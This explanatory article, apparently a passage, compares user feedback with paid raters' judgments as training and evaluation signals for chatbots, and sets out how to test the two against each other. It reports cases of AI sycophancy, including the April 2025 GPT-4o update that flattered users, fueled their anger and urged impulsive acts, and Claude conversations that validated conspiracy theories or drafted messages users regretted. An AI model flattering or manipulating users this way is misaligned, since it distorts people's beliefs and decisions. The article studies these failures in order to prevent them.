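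Complaints could provide a more informative reward, because they often describe the problem. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses that users had complained about. They gave it the complaint for one set of rewrites and only the original request for the other. They then trained two small models on each set, using conversations from two sources. The rewrites based on complaints led to better scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test with 80 short questions, but worse scores in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. In the worst case, the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

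*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that automated judges undervalue feedback. The researchers had a model plant mistakes in good responses. In one example, a database command that should have deleted inactive accounts deleted every account. Other models then tried to improve each response, once with feedback about the mistake and once without. The researchers looked at cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the mistake. An AI judge that hadn't seen the feedback picked the fixed version 81% of the time when a small model had written both versions, but only 55% when a large model had.

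With real complaints, the judge did even worse, choosing the fixed version in 54% of cases for the small model and 34% for the large one. These figures are less reliable because the automated check of whether a response had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24). But Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. A reward model given only the original request preferred the rewrite based on the complaint 19% of the time, compared with 48% when it was also given the complaint.

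A developer also has to decide which complaints apply to other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort complaints, and it classified 48% as applying to anyone asking the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a personal requirement. If the developer trains on that complaint as a general rule, the trained model may give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them.

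### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how user signals can mislead a developer in both training and testing. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

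Before release, OpenAI had three sources of evidence on how the model behaved.

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

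OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses, and usage patterns. OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by the same kind of feedback it had used as a reward. Ziegler and colleagues had warned against a similar reuse of paid raters.

The test results were good, but the experts were uneasy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

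The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognized the problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The fuller account followed on May 2 and announced changes to the release process:

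- Problems with a model's behavior can block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward, so how much of the problem came from that reward is unknown. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

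Chai's results also suggest that low ratings are more useful than high ones. A reward model that predicted whether users would give three or more stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted whether they would give the full four stars produced only a 1.2% increase, which could be due to chance. Praise can also reward bad behavior. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a chatbot for helping with requests it should have refused.

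### Sycophancy in paid raters' choices

Removing the thumbs reward wouldn't remove the pressure toward sycophancy, because paid raters also favor responses that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response the crowdworkers preferred. However, no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favored truthful responses.

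The researchers then tested 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the user and explained the mistake, and a persuasive response that agreed with the user. The crowdworkers didn't necessarily hold the misconception, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They couldn't look anything up. The researchers had also selected each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts to make it convincing, so ordinary flattery would probably fool fewer people.

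Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. To account for this, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to examine three collections of human choices. The grader assessed whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it.

| Who chose | Chosen response agreed more | Chosen response agreed less | Gap |
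|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena's public voters | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment's annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user's claim was valid. The three groups differed more when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the preference for agreement was +23.4 points among Arena's voters, +3.4 among Anthropic's crowdworkers and −2.3 among Community Alignment's annotators. As the stakes rose from low to high, the preference grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Arena's voters and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 among Anthropic's crowdworkers.

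These figures suggest that paid raters may resist flattery better than users when it matters most, but they don't establish it. The groups judged different responses to different prompts, and Arena's voters aren't typical users. Community Alignment also set out to study diverse values, so its annotators may have thought about the responses differently. To compare the groups properly, a developer would need both to judge the same pairs.

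### When users reward sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of advice about personal conflicts, reports that sycophantic responses raised people's ratings of quality by 0.38 points and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.51 points. The responses also made people more certain that they were right, by 1.08 points, and less willing to repair the conflict, by 0.53 points. A developer looking only at ratings and return visits would count the sycophantic responses as an improvement, despite these harms.

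Users don't always prefer a more flattering chatbot. In a decision-making experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants rated a more sycophantic chatbot very slightly lower than the standard one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. They were also only 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude for signs that the chatbot could distort people's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential to distort beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems received a thumbs up more often than average.

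Some of these users later regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, telling it "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Other users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude validated, and most of them kept believing the theories. Asking people a week later whether they are still satisfied would catch the regret over messages but probably miss the conspiracy beliefs.

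A model trained on people's preferences may also miss these problems. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, and it sometimes preferred the response with more potential to disempower the user.

### What each source can correct

User feedback can show a developer where its labeling guidelines are wrong. If raters keep choosing detailed responses and users keep asking for shorter versions, the developer should change what the guidelines say about length. Feedback can also show that the product is slow or confusing.

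Raters can check for invented facts, flattery and harm to other people in responses that users liked. They can also judge responses that nobody clicked on, so the training data doesn't depend entirely on the few users who give feedback.

Neither contractors nor users can reliably correct a mistake that both groups make. To correct it, the developer needs an expert, a program that tests the answer, or evidence of what happened when someone used the answer.

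### A test with the same pairs

A developer can compare users' preferences with raters' by having both judge the same responses. It asks a random sample of users for permission, then shows each of them two responses to a request they have just made. The responses appear in random order without the models' names. The user picks one or marks "no preference" and writes a sentence about what they needed.

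Three raters then judge each pair under their usual guidelines and time limit, without knowing what the user chose. Another three judge it after reading the user's sentence. If the second group matches users more often, the first group lacked information. If it doesn't, the developer should check whether the guidelines, the raters' skill or a real difference in taste explains the disagreement.

The margin of error for the agreement rate between users and raters is

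1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the agreement rate and n is the number of pairs. With 900 pairs and 70% agreement, it comes to 3 percentage points. If users have no preference on a fifth of pairs, the developer needs 1,125 pairs to get 900 usable ones. Each pair should come from a different person, because ten choices by one user reveal less about users in general than ten choices by ten users. Splitting the results into nine topics with 100 pairs each would raise the margin to about 9 points per topic.

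At the hypothetical price of $4.50 per comparison, having three raters compare each of 900 pairs would cost $12,150, and the second group would double that.

The developer should compare the result with how often raters agree with one another on these pairs, not with 100%. The table uses the earlier example, in which raters misread 15% of prompts, and shows how often a single rater would match a user if each made random slips on 17% of comparisons.

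| How well raters understand the request | Agreement between a rater and a user |
|---|---|
| They understand every prompt | 72% |
| They misread 15%, then match the user's preference by chance | 69% |
| They misread 15%, then tend to choose the opposite | 65% |

A test with 900 pairs can distinguish 65% from 72%, but it may miss the difference between 69% and 72%. Cutting the margin of error to 1.5 points takes about 3,600 pairs.

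### Adding later outcomes

The developer can catch faults that appear only in use by asking the user a week later whether the code ran, the form accepted the text, or they regretted sending the message. Experts can check the facts in both responses immediately.

A user will usually act on only one of the two responses, so a good outcome doesn't prove that the other would have failed. To compare outcomes fairly, the developer can train one reward model on users' choices and another on raters' choices, then randomly assign each new user to one of the two models. The assigned model picks which of several responses to show, as a reward model did at Chai. If users assigned to the raters' model solve their problems more often but give fewer thumbs up, the developer should trust the raters' labels more than the thumbs.

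The outcomes measured in a test have to differ from the signals used in training. If OpenAI's A/B test had also measured whether people made impulsive decisions they later regretted, for example, it might have revealed a problem that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings missed, but only if the test had run long enough.

### Consent and missing users

Even if users have accepted a chatbot's general terms, the developer should ask their permission before letting a contractor read a particular conversation. It should explain who will see the conversation and for how long, and let users withdraw. It should also remove names and other identifying details before sending anything to a vendor, especially since vendors have left confidential files open to the public. Removing the user's name doesn't protect everyone, because a request for relationship advice also describes someone who never gave permission.

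Researchers can study some patterns without reading individual conversations. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an automated tool that summarizes groups of similar conversations, but found that the summaries weren't always faithful. They also couldn't follow a person across conversations. A comparison test gives more detail but requires more access.

Asking for consent also changes the sample. Suppose personal requests make up 20% of all requests, and 10% of the users making them agree to take part, compared with 40% of other users. Personal requests would make up about 6% of the test, or 53 of 900 pairs. If raters match users on 50% of personal requests and 75% of the others, the true overall rate is 70%, but the measured rate would be about 73.5%.

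The developer could give the personal requests more weight, but a rate based on 53 pairs has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it would be better to recruit more people with such requests. This matters because Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment was concentrated in areas such as relationships and health, where people have good reason to refuse.

One way to get feedback from users is a paid study that people join knowing researchers will read what they write. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers recruited 500 US adults who described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each person had a short conversation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, labeled only A, B and C, and chose one to keep talking to. A developer could give contractors the same conversations and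 compare their choices with the participants' choices. The participants would still differ from ordinary users, since people who join a paid study may bring less painful problems.

### Reading the results

| Users and raters | Later outcomes or expert checks | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Support their choice | The labels suit this kind of request | Keep the guidelines and repeat the test when the model or users change |
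| Agree | Favor the other response | Both groups share a weakness | Use experts or automated checks, since more votes won't help |
| Disagree | Support users | Raters lack context or follow a bad rule | Show raters more context or revise the guidelines |
| Disagree | Support raters | Users missed an error or rewarded flattery | Keep the raters' labels and give thumbs less weight |
| Disagree | Show no difference | The two groups have different tastes | Let users choose a style, or keep both preferences in the data |

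The developer should group the results by type of request before acting on them. Users may be right about the length of emails while raters are right about medical doses, and the overall agreement rate would not show either pattern.

It should also send experts a random sample of the pairs on which everyone agreed, to look for shared mistakes.

When a rater disagrees with a user, the user wasn't necessarily careless. The AI judges in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues often overlooked real corrections because they didn't know what the user had complained about, and a rater without that information could do the same. If raters switch to the user's choice after reading what the user needed, the developer should fix the labeling form before retraining or replacing the raters.
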